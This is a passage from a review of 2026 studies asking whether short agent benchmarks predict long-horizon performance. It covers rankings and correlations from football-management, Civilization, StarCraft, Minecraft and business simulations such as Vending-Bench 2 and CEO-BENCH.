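The most direct test would be to run the same models in a short arena and a long strategic task, with similar harnesses, and compare the two rankings. Six papers from 2026 come close to this design, but none follows it. They compare the early years of a simulation with its end, short jobs with long ones, public tests with hidden ones, or interrupted runs with complete ones. Their evidence is therefore indirect, and only one has models compete against rivals.

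Comparing rankings from separate published studies doesn't work well either. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first of seven models in *Cattle Trade* but tenth of 15 in FM-Bench, the football-management simulation. Its rank could have dropped even if it had played equally well in both, because the other models in the card game were cheap ones, while most of those in FM-Bench were their developers' flagships.

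### Twenty seasons in charge of a club

In FM-Bench (August 2026), the study with rivals, Wang and colleagues give each model one club in a league of 16. Each club drafts 25 players from the same pool with the same budget. The players are fictional, so knowledge of real football doesn't help. A run has 340 to 400 decision stops, and each one starts a new conversation in which the agent gets a summary of the club's position and its own notebook. It can look up old league tables and transfers, but it can see its earlier plans and reasons only if it wrote them down.

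On the solo track, each model competes against 15 clubs that all follow the same script, five each at easy, medium and hard settings. Every model played this track on three seeds. In the Arena, all 15 models and one scripted club share one world, so a player who signs for one club is unavailable to the others. The Arena ran once, on a fourth seed.

The final score adds three logarithms:

S = 18 ln(1 + H/60) ± 10 ln(1 + |V|/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

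H is total honours points, with 100 for a league title and 20 for a top-four finish. V is the change in the club's net worth since the first day, so the middle term is negative if the club has lost value. M is the value of the squad. V and M are in millions, adjusted for inflation, and use averages over the last three seasons. Because of the logarithm, the first title adds 17.7 points, the second 8.7 and the tenth only 1.8. A manager who is sacked or bankrupts the club can restart up to three times, at a growing discount. A run that ends for good at the halfway point keeps at most 28% of a positive score.

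Four scripts provide reference points for these scores. One that can read the hidden information, including every player's true ability and the lowest price each seller would take, averaged 95.5. A careful rule-following manager averaged 17.1, one that never acts averaged −0.9, and one that acts at random averaged −17.2. Claude Fable 5 came first among the models with 90.9. Thirteen others averaged between 68 and 89, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with 36.9.

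Six people who had never played the game also tried one seed each without practice, so this compares the models with beginners. Four were permanently fired in the game and scored between −3.8 and 5.4, below the careful script. The other two scored 60.0 and 74.6, and the higher score was level with that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked 13th of the 15 models. One person worked out that contracts should always run for the maximum five years, because players improve and money loses value, and followed that rule for the rest of the game, while no model wrote down such a rule.

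### What the better managers did

Wang and colleagues measured six behaviours to find out what separates high scores from low ones. The correlations below are across the 15 models on the solo track.

| Behaviour | Measure | Correlation with score | Claude Fable 5 (1st) | A contrasting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame | long-term investments per season, last four years against earlier | −0.58 | fell from 2.4 to 0.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: rose from 2.4 to 3.3 |
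| Use of cash | cash at season's end as a share of net worth | −0.50 | 80% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 196% |
| Renewals | months left on a contract when talks open | +0.45 | 18 | Claude Opus 4.8: 10 |
| Bargaining | offers made per player bought | – | 9 | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 73 |
| Notebook upkeep | similarity of the text from one season's end to the next (1 = unchanged) | – | 0.39 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.91 |
| Computation | tokens used | −0.19 | 24 million | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 194 million |

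GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notebook, so the current state of the club got lost among old entries. Claude Sonnet 5, with a similarity of 0.20, had the opposite problem and rewrote so much each season that no plan lasted long enough to be carried out. The winner kept the outline of its strategy and updated the facts. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which came last, had a similarity of 0.31, not far from the winner's, so similarity doesn't distinguish good editing from bad.

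These correlations call for some caution because, with only 15 models, chance sometimes produces correlations close to the strongest ones here. The team also tried three other measures and dropped them when the sign of the correlation changed between seeds. Part of the pattern also comes from the scoring rule. It counts cash beyond three times the annual wage bill at only 30% of its value and an unfinished facility at half, so hoarding cash and building late directly lower the score.

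Of the six behaviours, bargaining is the closest to what a short arena tests, and all the models were poor at it. The script that knows the sellers' limits closes every purchase with one offer, while the median model needed 30. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 45 and still came fourth, so a model can apparently bargain badly and still run a successful club. This weakens the idea that failing a short test rules out success on a long one. Other behaviours, such as early renewals and stopping investment in time, only show up over several seasons.

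### Early standings and final standings

On solo seed 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score after five and ten years but finished 12th. Grok 4.5 rose from 13th after five years to third at the end. The rank correlation between the interim and final standings was 0.19 at year 5, about 0.48 at year 10 (calculated from the season-by-season scores), and 0.78 at year 15. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter game would have ranked the models differently.

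The rise from 0.19 to 0.78 should be interpreted cautiously because the final score includes titles won in earlier years. The correlation must approach 1 near the end, even if good early play doesn't predict good later play. If managers' results were pure luck, with each year adding a random amount to their scores, their standings after 5, 10 and 15 years would still correlate with the final standings at about 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlations on seed 1 are lower than these at every stage.

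Comparing the order at year 15 with the points each model gained afterward removes the overlap. The correlation is about 0.02, so the standings three-quarters of the way through the game gave almost no information about which model would gain the most in the last quarter. This is partly due to the logarithm, since a leader with nine titles gets fewer points for its next one than a rival with three. The last five years also counted for a lot, and every model gained more points in them than in the previous five.

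At year 5, ten of the 15 models were within 4.7 points of one another, so small chance events decided their ranks. A low correlation at that stage therefore doesn't mean that a clear order later reversed. By the end, the gap between best and worst had grown from 17.2 points to 37.3.

Seed 1 is only one world, and in the Arena the early rankings were closer to the final ones. Scores after five years had a correlation of 0.69 with final scores. Much of that correlation comes from the three lowest-ranked models at year 5, which stayed in the bottom three, two of them because they used up their restarts. Among the other 12 models, the correlation was 0.39.

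The choice of world affects the ranking about as much as the last five years of a run do. The final ranking on seed 1 has a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking by three-seed average, even though seed 1 supplies a third of each average. The rankings at year 15 and year 20 have the same correlation with each other.

### How far two long runs agree

Wang and colleagues describe in words how the rankings changed from the solo track to the Arena, and the ranks in their two results tables can be used to measure that change. The calculation here, which is not from the paper, leaves out the scripted club, ranks the 15 models on each track, and squares the difference between each model's two ranks.

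| Model | Solo rank | Arena rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 10 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
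| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 14 | 7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 236. Spearman's formula for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − 1,416/3,360, or about 0.58. To see what that means, take any two of the 15 models. There are 105 such pairs, and the two tracks put 75 of them (71%) in the same order. Coin flips would get about half.

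With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.58 between the two tracks is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.84, so the tracks could agree closely or hardly at all. The interval comes from a common approximation that converts ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 0.66 here, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or 0.29. The limits are 1.96 standard errors either side of z, converted back to correlations. By the same method, the year-5 correlation of 0.19 has an interval from −0.36 to 0.64. With 50 models, a correlation of 0.58 would have an interval of about 0.36 to 0.74.

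The 0.58 agreement between the solo and Arena rankings comes from two 20-year tests of the same game, with the same models and harness, so it doesn't show whether short runs predict long ones. The tests differ in rivals, seed and the number of runs behind each score (three on the solo track and one in the Arena), and the data can't separate the effects of these differences. Some Arena places are also close to ties, with third, fourth and fifth within 1.2 points. If two long tests this similar agree only moderately, a ten-minute card game would probably be no better at predicting either of them.

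A buyer who wants a single good model cares more about the top of the list than the rest of it. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra came second and third on the solo track but ninth and tenth in the Arena. The same model won both tracks, though, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were in the bottom three on both.

Competing against other models probably accounts for some of the change in rankings. Against scripted clubs, the four best runs each ended in an unbroken string of league titles. In the Arena, ten different models won the league at least once, and the defending champion kept the title only twice in 19 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash led the table after five years, but it traded constantly (452 offers over the whole run, compared with the winner's 91), lost its job twice and finished 13th. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players,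 but it ended the game with about 2,100 million unspent.

### Longer tasks without rivals

Studies in which agents have no opponents use more tasks, and most of their scores are easier to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Its short tasks take a person up to five minutes, and its very long ones take at least two hours. Every model did worse on the very long tasks than on the short ones, and the average pass rate fell from 76% to 52%. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest pass rate on the short tasks (94.9%) but came fourth on the very long ones (66.7%), where MiniMax M2.5 led with 82.8%.

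Despite GLM's fall, the rankings on short and very long tasks have a correlation of about 0.80. All of that positive correlation comes from the differences between three separate groups of models, with four strong ones, four in the middle, and two that fail most tasks of any real length. Within the strong group the correlation is −0.5, and within the middle group it is −0.8. Groups of four are too small for these negative figures to mean much, and the strong models' short-task results were within two percentage points of each other, with error margins of four or five. The short tasks were therefore no use for choosing among the top four.

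Two tests can rank models similarly just because the comparison mixes generations of models. A newer, larger model usually beats an older, smaller one at chess, haggling and running a simulated company, so almost any two tests will agree that a 2026 model is better than a 2024 one, even if the tests measure unrelated skills. Even bargaining and spelling scores could be highly correlated in such a comparison. It is more informative to compare models of about the same age and price, which are also the ones buyers have trouble choosing between.

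The "very long" tasks in this study are also long only by human standards. The harness stopped every episode after at most 70 steps, and some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls. Between the short and the very long tasks, average progress (the weighted share of subtasks completed) fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on programming tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. Khanal and colleagues also report that in an early trial, three free models used up their daily allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their pass rates by up to 15%.

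*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has longer real running times, with six models spending 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 jobs, such as speeding up the software that trains and serves AI models. An agent's score is the best result it has submitted so far. After a quarter of the time, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by an average rank score of 84.0 to 79.2. By the halfway point Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and the order of all six models stayed the same at every later checkpoint. The early leader lost here too, but the order settled much sooner than on FM-Bench's seed 1. A best-so-far score can't go down, which helps to keep the order in place, whereas a football club can lose in later seasons what it won in earlier ones.

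Hu and colleagues also tested whether several short runs can replace a long one. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the same total computing time, as either one full run or four runs of a quarter the length, and kept the best of the four. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's score on jobs that optimise a single calculation, 96.9% on those that optimise a component of a larger system, and only 77.3% on those that optimise a whole training or serving system. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six jobs, while Claude did better with short runs on three, including both single-calculation jobs. On those two jobs, a comparison based on short runs would have favoured Claude more than one based on long runs.

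The strongest agreement comes from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026). It trains classifiers on recorded runs of other agents to predict whether a new agent will pass its task, and ends a run early only when a prediction is confident enough. In one recorded run of 45 steps, the agent made its only change to the code at step 23 and spent the remaining steps on further testing, so stopping there would have given the same result. On three benchmarks, with 16, 37 and 22 agents, the rankings after early stopping correlated with those from complete runs at 0.959 to 0.994.

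Those figures are weak evidence about short games, because the method cut only 13% to 26% of the steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, about 65% of the runs went to the end, so most of the results were necessarily the same in both rankings. A classifier can also recognize a correct bug fix because a fix is either right or wrong, whereas nothing at year 5 of a football simulation settles the result.

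Early evidence seems better suited to dropping agents than to picking a winner, because Shi and colleagues found that failure was easier to predict than success. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, 89% to 97% of predicted failures were correct at the settings they recommend. When the agent's harness was new to the classifier, only 61% to 69% of predicted successes were correct at the lower thresholds. On Toolathlon, which tests the use of many tools, the classifier rarely reached the confidence needed to predict a success.

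### Separate tests as predictors

A short arena is a separate test with its own rules, so the most comparable studies are those that check one test against another. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that organisers should judge a ranking by its predictive validity, meaning how well it predicts the order on tasks that weren't used to produce it. Their main evidence is a competition with 149 teams in which agents helped to maintain industrial equipment. The organisers ranked entries on public tasks and then on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for planning, across 20 teams, and −0.13 for execution, across 13 teams (95% interval roughly −0.64 to 0.45).

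The execution figure comes from a small field, so its interval is wide enough to include both moderate agreement and an almost complete reversal. Patel and colleagues call it only suggestive, though they later count it as partial support for their position. The planning figure is firmer, but the 20 teams had only eight distinct public planning scores, so the public ranking contained many ties. Patel and colleagues also cite Exgentic, an analysis that compared rankings across six agent benchmarks and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.85.

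These correlations show how much a ranking can shift when only the tasks change and the length stays the same. A short game and a simulated company differ in their tasks, scoring and opponents as well as in length. A correlation of 0.5 between them would not show that length matters, because different tasks alone could produce it. To separate the effect of length from the effect of task, a study would also need to compare the long task with a short version of it, with stages of equal difficulty, as the horizon residual does.

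*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 29 existing benchmarks with progress on 71 research and engineering tasks that run for hours. Some of the benchmarks are short question sets and others test agents, but none is a contest between models. The benchmarks associated with a high final score differed from those associated with continued improvement. For systems and software engineering, tests of programming and execution tracked the final score more closely, while tests of scientific reasoning tracked how often a model was still improving near the end. A single ranking from one short test would not show that difference. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores early on, but their scores later diverged.

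These correlations rest on only about five models per category. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 14 of those have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given order. An unrelated benchmark therefore has a 12% chance of reaching 0.7, and about three or four out of 29 unrelated benchmarks would be expected to do so. Zheng and colleagues found eight at that level for continued improvement on optimisation tasks, and seven of the eight correlations stayed positive when they changed the time window and the threshold for what counts as an improvement. That is better than chance would suggest, but benchmarks that measure similar skills tend to agree with one another, so the eight results are not independent.

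They also fitted a growth curve to roughly the first 60% of each run and used it to predict the remaining scores, with an average error of 2.3 points out of 100. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.1. The early part of an engineering run therefore predicted the rest quite well, though much of that is because the later score includes the earlier one, as in FM-Bench. On average, 83% of the models improved on a task in the first interval and 48% in the last.

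If the true correlation between scores in a short arena and on a long strategic task were 0.5, a study would need about 29 models, all from the same generation, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. With 15 models, as in FM-Bench, the true correlation would have to be about 0.67 for the same chance.

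## What do Civilization, StarCraft and Minecraft show about longer games?

A full game of Civilization V takes about 375 turns, several times as many as the card game *Cattle Trade*. Players start with a few settlers, found cities, research technologies and raise armies, and income from a city founded on turn 30 may pay for the army that fights on turn 200. StarCraft II players also build an economy and fight an enemy, but the game runs in real time and usually ends within half an hour. Minecraft has no fixed length. Players gather materials and build things with them, usually without a rival to defeat.

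These games require many small decisions. Midway through a Civilization game, a player may have to give orders to ten cities and fifty units. Developers therefore have to choose how much to leave to scripts, and that choice determines what the score measures. If scripts move the units, the result depends on the model's choice of policy and the quality of the scripts. If the model also moves the units, it may lose because of a bad plan, clumsy handling of its army, or commands that the game rejected.

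This division of labour predates language models. *Terra Nova*, a 2025 paper presenting an environment modelled on Civilization V, reports that in 2010 Amato and Shani trained a program to play Civilization IV by choosing among four styles of play, which a pre-programmed controller carried out.

### Who decides what in Civilization

*CivRealm* (2024) connected language models to Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, partly because turn-based play gives a model time to think and diplomacy takes place in words. Four later studies used larger samples or stronger models.

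In two of the Civilization studies, the model sets policy and scripts do the rest. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces only the strategic part of the computer player in Civilization V, using a version of the game that volunteers have improved for more than a decade. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns the same system into a benchmark. A different benchmark, also called *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), uses Civilization VI and has the model give every order itself. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) also has the model give the orders, in Freeciv.

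| Study | Game | The model chooses | Opponents | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Vox Deorum | Civilization V, 4 players | victory to aim for, military and economic priorities, research, policies, diplomatic attitude | three built-in AI players | 1,408 |
| Chen and colleagues, CivBench | Civilization V, 8 players | the same, partly through 34 numerical weights | other models and built-in AI players | 307 |
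| Andrews and colleagues, CivBench | Civilization VI, over 300 turns | everything, through 76 tools | built-in AI players | 23 |
| Liu and colleagues | Freeciv, 120 turns | research, city production, unit orders | three built-in AI players | 360 per agent |

### When the model only sets policy

In Vox Deorum, the model reads a text report after every turn and adjusts the priorities that the scripts follow. Selecting the "LosingMoney" strategy, for example, lowers the priority of expanding the army and raises the priority of buildings that earn gold. Two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, won about as often as the built-in AI did in 919 games of its own. The estimated differences were −2.7 and −1.6 percentage points, both well within the range of chance. For GPT-OSS-120B, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 6.5 points worse to 1 point better. The choice of civilization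 had a much larger effect. Playing as Songhai added 32 points, and playing as Babylon subtracted 19.

A tie like this could mean that the models are as good at strategy as the expert-written rules, or that strategy hardly matters when the scripts are this good. The models did change how the games were won. GPT-OSS-120B was 31.5 points more likely than the built-in AI to win by conquest. But the tie is weak evidence about whether a model can keep track of a long plan, because on each of the 375 turns the model saw only the current state, the events of the last turn, and its own last decision with the reasons for it.

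The later benchmark included a control, a "null agent" that kept every strategic weight at its default and picked technologies and policies at random while the scripts moved the units. It rated 1339 on an Elo scale where the built-in AI has 1500. By the Elo formula, it would finish ahead of the built-in AI in about 28% of pairings. Good strategy therefore adds roughly 22 percentage points, and a player with almost no strategy does fairly well on the scripts alone.

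All seven models tested beat the null agent, but none consistently beat the built-in AI. Each model played in two set-ups, one with the full report and one in which a weaker model condensed the details into briefings. Four of the 14 combinations were statistically level with the built-in AI, and Kimi-K2.5 with briefings had the highest rating, 1503. The briefings raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points and Qwen-3.5's by 75 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99, so the ranking depends heavily on the set-up. The test did not include the strongest models of early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

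Chen and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate every player's chance of winning at every turn. They based these ratings on those estimates rather than on wins alone, because a game with eight players has only one winner. Some ratings still took many games to settle. Qwen-3.5 without briefings was rated about 1550 after its first few games, 1450 by the twentieth and near 1425 after fifty or sixty. At roughly 24 hours of machine time per game, sixty games take two months on one machine.

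Most of the models also switched the type of victory they were pursuing only two to six times per game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI, and they mostly did so when they were already losing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pursued a scientific victory in nearly 90% of its 28 games. Each of those games included two copies of it, one with briefings and one without, so the copies were competing for the same victory. It isn't clear whether switching less is a fault, since the built-in AI may switch too often. In the earlier study, though, models that were losing a war sometimes switched to a strategy meant for finishing off a beaten enemy, which hastened their defeat.

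### When the model gives every order

The Civilization VI benchmark tests much more of the game, and the models did much worse. Andrews and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 six to eight times each and Kimi-K2.5 once. The models won three of the 23 games, all by scientific victory on the easier of the two maps. None won on the other map, where conquest was the only way to win. A run cost between $31 and $229 and took two to eight hours. Final scores varied about as much between runs of the same model as between different models, so the team does not rank the models.

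A human player sees the map, the scores and the health of each unit without asking, but the agent sees only what its queries return. All the models received a guide of more than 200 lines, which advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning. They checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In eight of the 20 defeats, the agent didn't check in the last 20 turns, although a check would have revealed the threat. Andrews and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove a check would have prevented the defeat.

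They also measured whether agents did what they said they would do. The agents kept a diary, and a language model extracted 142 concrete commitments from it, such as "Found second city". An agent got full credit for a commitment it carried out within ten turns and half credit for one it partly carried out. Scores ranged from 48% to 66% across the three main models. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the overall score only from 58% to 63%, so most broken commitments weren't just late. Some may have been sensible changes of plan, which this measure counts as failures.

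Much of this looks like a failure of execution, since the guide listed what to watch and the agents had written down what to do. But execution is hard to separate from planning in practice, because an agent that doesn't know a rival is about to win can't plan to stop it.

The Freeciv experiments show how much basic competence can matter. Liu and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, with five prompting designs. In the best design, from *SAGA* (2026), a planner writes separate plans for six controllers (technology, government, diplomacy, cities, expansion and the military), so that an emergency in one area doesn't disrupt the others. It averaged a final score of 13.2, compared with 7.4 for the model on its own, but the game rejected 41.6% of its decisions. After the team trained the same model by reinforcement learning, its best version scored 23.4 and the game rejected 0.4% of its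 decisions.

Legal moves don't explain the whole gain, because one of CivRealm's designs had far fewer rejections than SAGA (16.2%) and still scored lower. But the team trained versions with five different reward signals, some with much longer horizons than others, and all five scored between 21.3 and 23.4. That suggests most of the improvement came from learning to play the game at all, and only a little from learning to plan.

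### StarCraft II

StarCraft players collect minerals and gas, build a base and an army, and try to destroy an opponent whose territory they mostly can't see. In *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023) built TextStarCraft II, an environment that turns the game into text. They tested ten models, most of which beat the game's built-in AI at level 5. The environment has no commands for controlling individual units, so the models set policy, as in Vox Deorum. In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested both large-scale decisions and unit control and concluded that the game was still a challenge for language models.

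In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of individual units in full games of StarCraft II. Their agent uses a language model first as a planner, which writes an instruction such as "Build a Barracks", and then as an executor, which turns the instruction into a formatted command specifying which unit should build what, and where. Further checks catch commands that are impossible or that break a list of expert rules, so some of the strategy comes from the people who wrote the rules.

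Each model played 60 games against the built-in AI at level 6. DeepSeek-V3 won 73% of them and Qwen2.5-7B won 55%, though only 48% of Qwen2.5-7B's commands were valid. Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B further on selected moves from winning games. Its share of valid commands rose to 86% and its win rate to 72%, while the average length of its winning games fell from 812 seconds to 410. Better execution probably explains a good part of the improvement. But Qwen3-8B, with 73% valid commands, won only 45% of its games, less than Qwen2.5-7B won before the extra training. With 60 games, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the difference between 45% and 55% may be luck.

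DeepSeek-V3's wins at level 6 lasted a little over six minutes on average, or about 250 steps at Shen and colleagues' count of one step per 1.5 seconds. A StarCraft game can therefore have hundreds of steps and still end in a few minutes. The built-in AI also follows a script, so a win shows that a model can build an economy and an army quickly and in the right order, but not that it could keep up a plan through a long war against an opponent that learns.

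Later work has mostly tried to improve the agents' decisions. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) notes that most existing methods lack a learned model of how the game will respond to a move, which an agent could use to test the move before making it.

### Minecraft and Atari

A third arrangement comes from Minecraft, where the model writes the scripts. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) describes Voyager, a 2023 agent that built up a toolkit of skills as executable code. Once an agent has working code for mining iron, it can call that code with a single line 5,000 steps later without having to remember how the job is done. A good result then reflects programming as much as strategy. *Compiled Agency* (2026) applies the idea to StarCraft II and Civilization, with coding agents acting as researchers who develop game-playing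 AI.

Most of the Minecraft work does not measure success against a rival. *Project Sid* (2024) placed 50 to 100 agents in a single society and 500 to 1,000 in several interacting societies. It reports that agents took up professions, obeyed collective rules and spread religion. No agent was trying to win, so these results describe social behaviour and can't show which model is the better strategist. *MineExplorer* (2026) tests exploration, which is at most a part of strategy.

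The 2025 benchmark *TextAtari* has the longest episodes, at up to 100,000 steps. It has nearly 100 tasks, each in four versions: basic, obscured, with the game's manual added, and with reference material added. Comparing a model's scores across the versions shows how much it relies on what it already knows about a game. The original tests used small open-weight models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform. Games like Pong are also easier than their step count suggests because, like chess, they require almost no memory.

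### Early leads and final results

None of these studies ranked its models in a short arena, so they can't show directly whether the same models do well in both short arenas and longer games. CivRealm comes closest, with full games as well as mini-games for development, battle and diplomacy. Chen and colleagues summarise its results by saying that agents played the mini-games adequately but struggled to survive the full game. CivRealm's reinforcement-learning agents (trained by trial and error, without a language model) tended to build too many units, which raised their score in the short term but held back their growth.

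Liu and colleagues compared pairs of positions to measure how often the one with the higher current score led to the lower final score, which they call a scoreboard trap. Under Freeciv's default rules, 26% of pairs were traps. The rate was 55% in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. Across eight strategy games, the share of traps ranged from 8% to 68%.

In Freeciv, the score during the game was a worse predictor of the final score when games were longer. The correlation between the two was 0.81 in games of 60 turns but only 0.12 in games of 80 turns. Such a steep drop over 20 extra turns may be partly due to the particular games in the sample, but it is consistent with the football simulation, where standings after five years were a poor predictor of the final standings on one of the seeds. Similarly, in 146 of 551 Civilization V games, the winner was not the player with the strongest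 position over the game as a whole, and the in-game score was a good predictor only for victories by conquest.

Current models do worse than chance at spotting these traps. Given text descriptions of two Freeciv positions and asked which would end better, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 34% of trap pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33%, when chance is 50%. Warning the models that scores can mislead barely helped. On the other pairs, where the higher score did lead to the better result, they were right 77% to 82% of the time. If 26% of pairs are traps, GPT-6 Astra would be right in 66% to 70% of all pairs, compared with 74% for always picking the higher score.

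The descriptions did contain enough information to do better. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the outcomes of such positions, and it got 77.5% of the trap pairs right. The frontier models' results should be read cautiously for two reasons. Many of the "final scores" came from games that Freeciv's own scripts took over and finished, and a position that suits a script may not suit a stronger player. GPT-6 Astra also did better under a second set of Freeciv rules, scoring 49%, about what guessing would achieve.

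The same weakness appeared in chess, where four of five frontier models did worse than chance on trap pairs. A short game can therefore expose poor long-term judgement if the test measures how well models assess positions as well as how often they win.

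## How well do models run a simulated business for months or years?

A business simulation, unlike the strategy games, ends with an amount of money that reflects every decision the agent made, including those in months when little happened. The sequel to Vending-Bench and four benchmarks from other teams now cover vending machines, startups, freelancing and online retail.

### One vending machine for a year

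Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them, bargains over prices and places orders. The goods arrive at a storage room, and the agent moves them to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine. The agent owes $2 a day for the location and goes out of business if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, so stock left in the machine doesn't count.

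Andon Labs added several problems to the simulated year after running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one deal and then push another. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier can close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the published score is the mean of five runs.

The leaderboard listed 63 models on 23 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra was first with $15,514.70, about 31 times its starting money.

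| Rank | Model | Mean final balance | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| 5 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 |
| 7 | GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 |
| 9 | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 |
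| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 |

Astra's lead is large compared with these spreads, but most of the other gaps are not. Five runs are too few to tell whether Claude Opus 5 is better than Claude Opus 4.7, which finished $245 behind it, or how the models in sixth to eighth place should rank. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding cheaper suppliers.

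The score has no maximum, so Andon Labs estimated what a good player could earn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the estimate as roughly $63,000. The estimate assumes that the player collects sales data for 60 days and then finds the best way to stock the machine. It also assumes that the player bargains suppliers down to half price and sells family-size Doritos, the most profitable product any model found in the first round of tests. The player would then earn $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or a little over $62,000.

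Astra earned about a quarter of that. Epoch AI concludes that even top models capture only a small fraction of skilled-human performance, but the $63,000 is a calculated estimate rather than a person's actual earnings. It may be too high because it assumes that the half-price deal lasts until the end of the year, although the benchmark's suppliers can raise their prices or disappear. It may also be too low, since a machine can sell more valuable things than crisps, and Andon Labs' real machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500.

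### Startups with hidden customers and dishonest clients

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a fictional software company called NovaMind for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash left at the end. The run ends early if cash falls below zero. The agent writes Python code that calls 34 tools, covering prices, advertising, product development, customer support and negotiations with large clients. It can also query a company database of 19 tables.

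The hardest part is working out what customers want. Customers fall into 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden budget and a minimum quality that rises with the price. Suppose a customer accepts a quality of 40 at $20 a month but demands 60 at $50. A product of quality 50 will sell to that customer at $20 but not at $50, and the agent sees only that the sale didn't happen. It has to infer preferences from subscriptions, cancellations and complaints on simulated social media. The agent also has to pay for advertising immediately, while subscription payments arrive monthly and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

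Sixteen models each ran the simulated business three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models ended any run with more than the starting $1 million, and none matched a rule-based script that uses no language model.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based script | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
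| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.08 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |

To find out what separated the better runs, Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with three of the weakest models. One advertising channel works best for each customer group, and random spending would put 20% of the budget there. The two strong models spent more than 20% on the best channel, and the weak ones spent less. The strong models also forecast their company's cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. Their memos contained the word "if" more often, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of planning for different outcomes, although a model can write "if" without planning anything.

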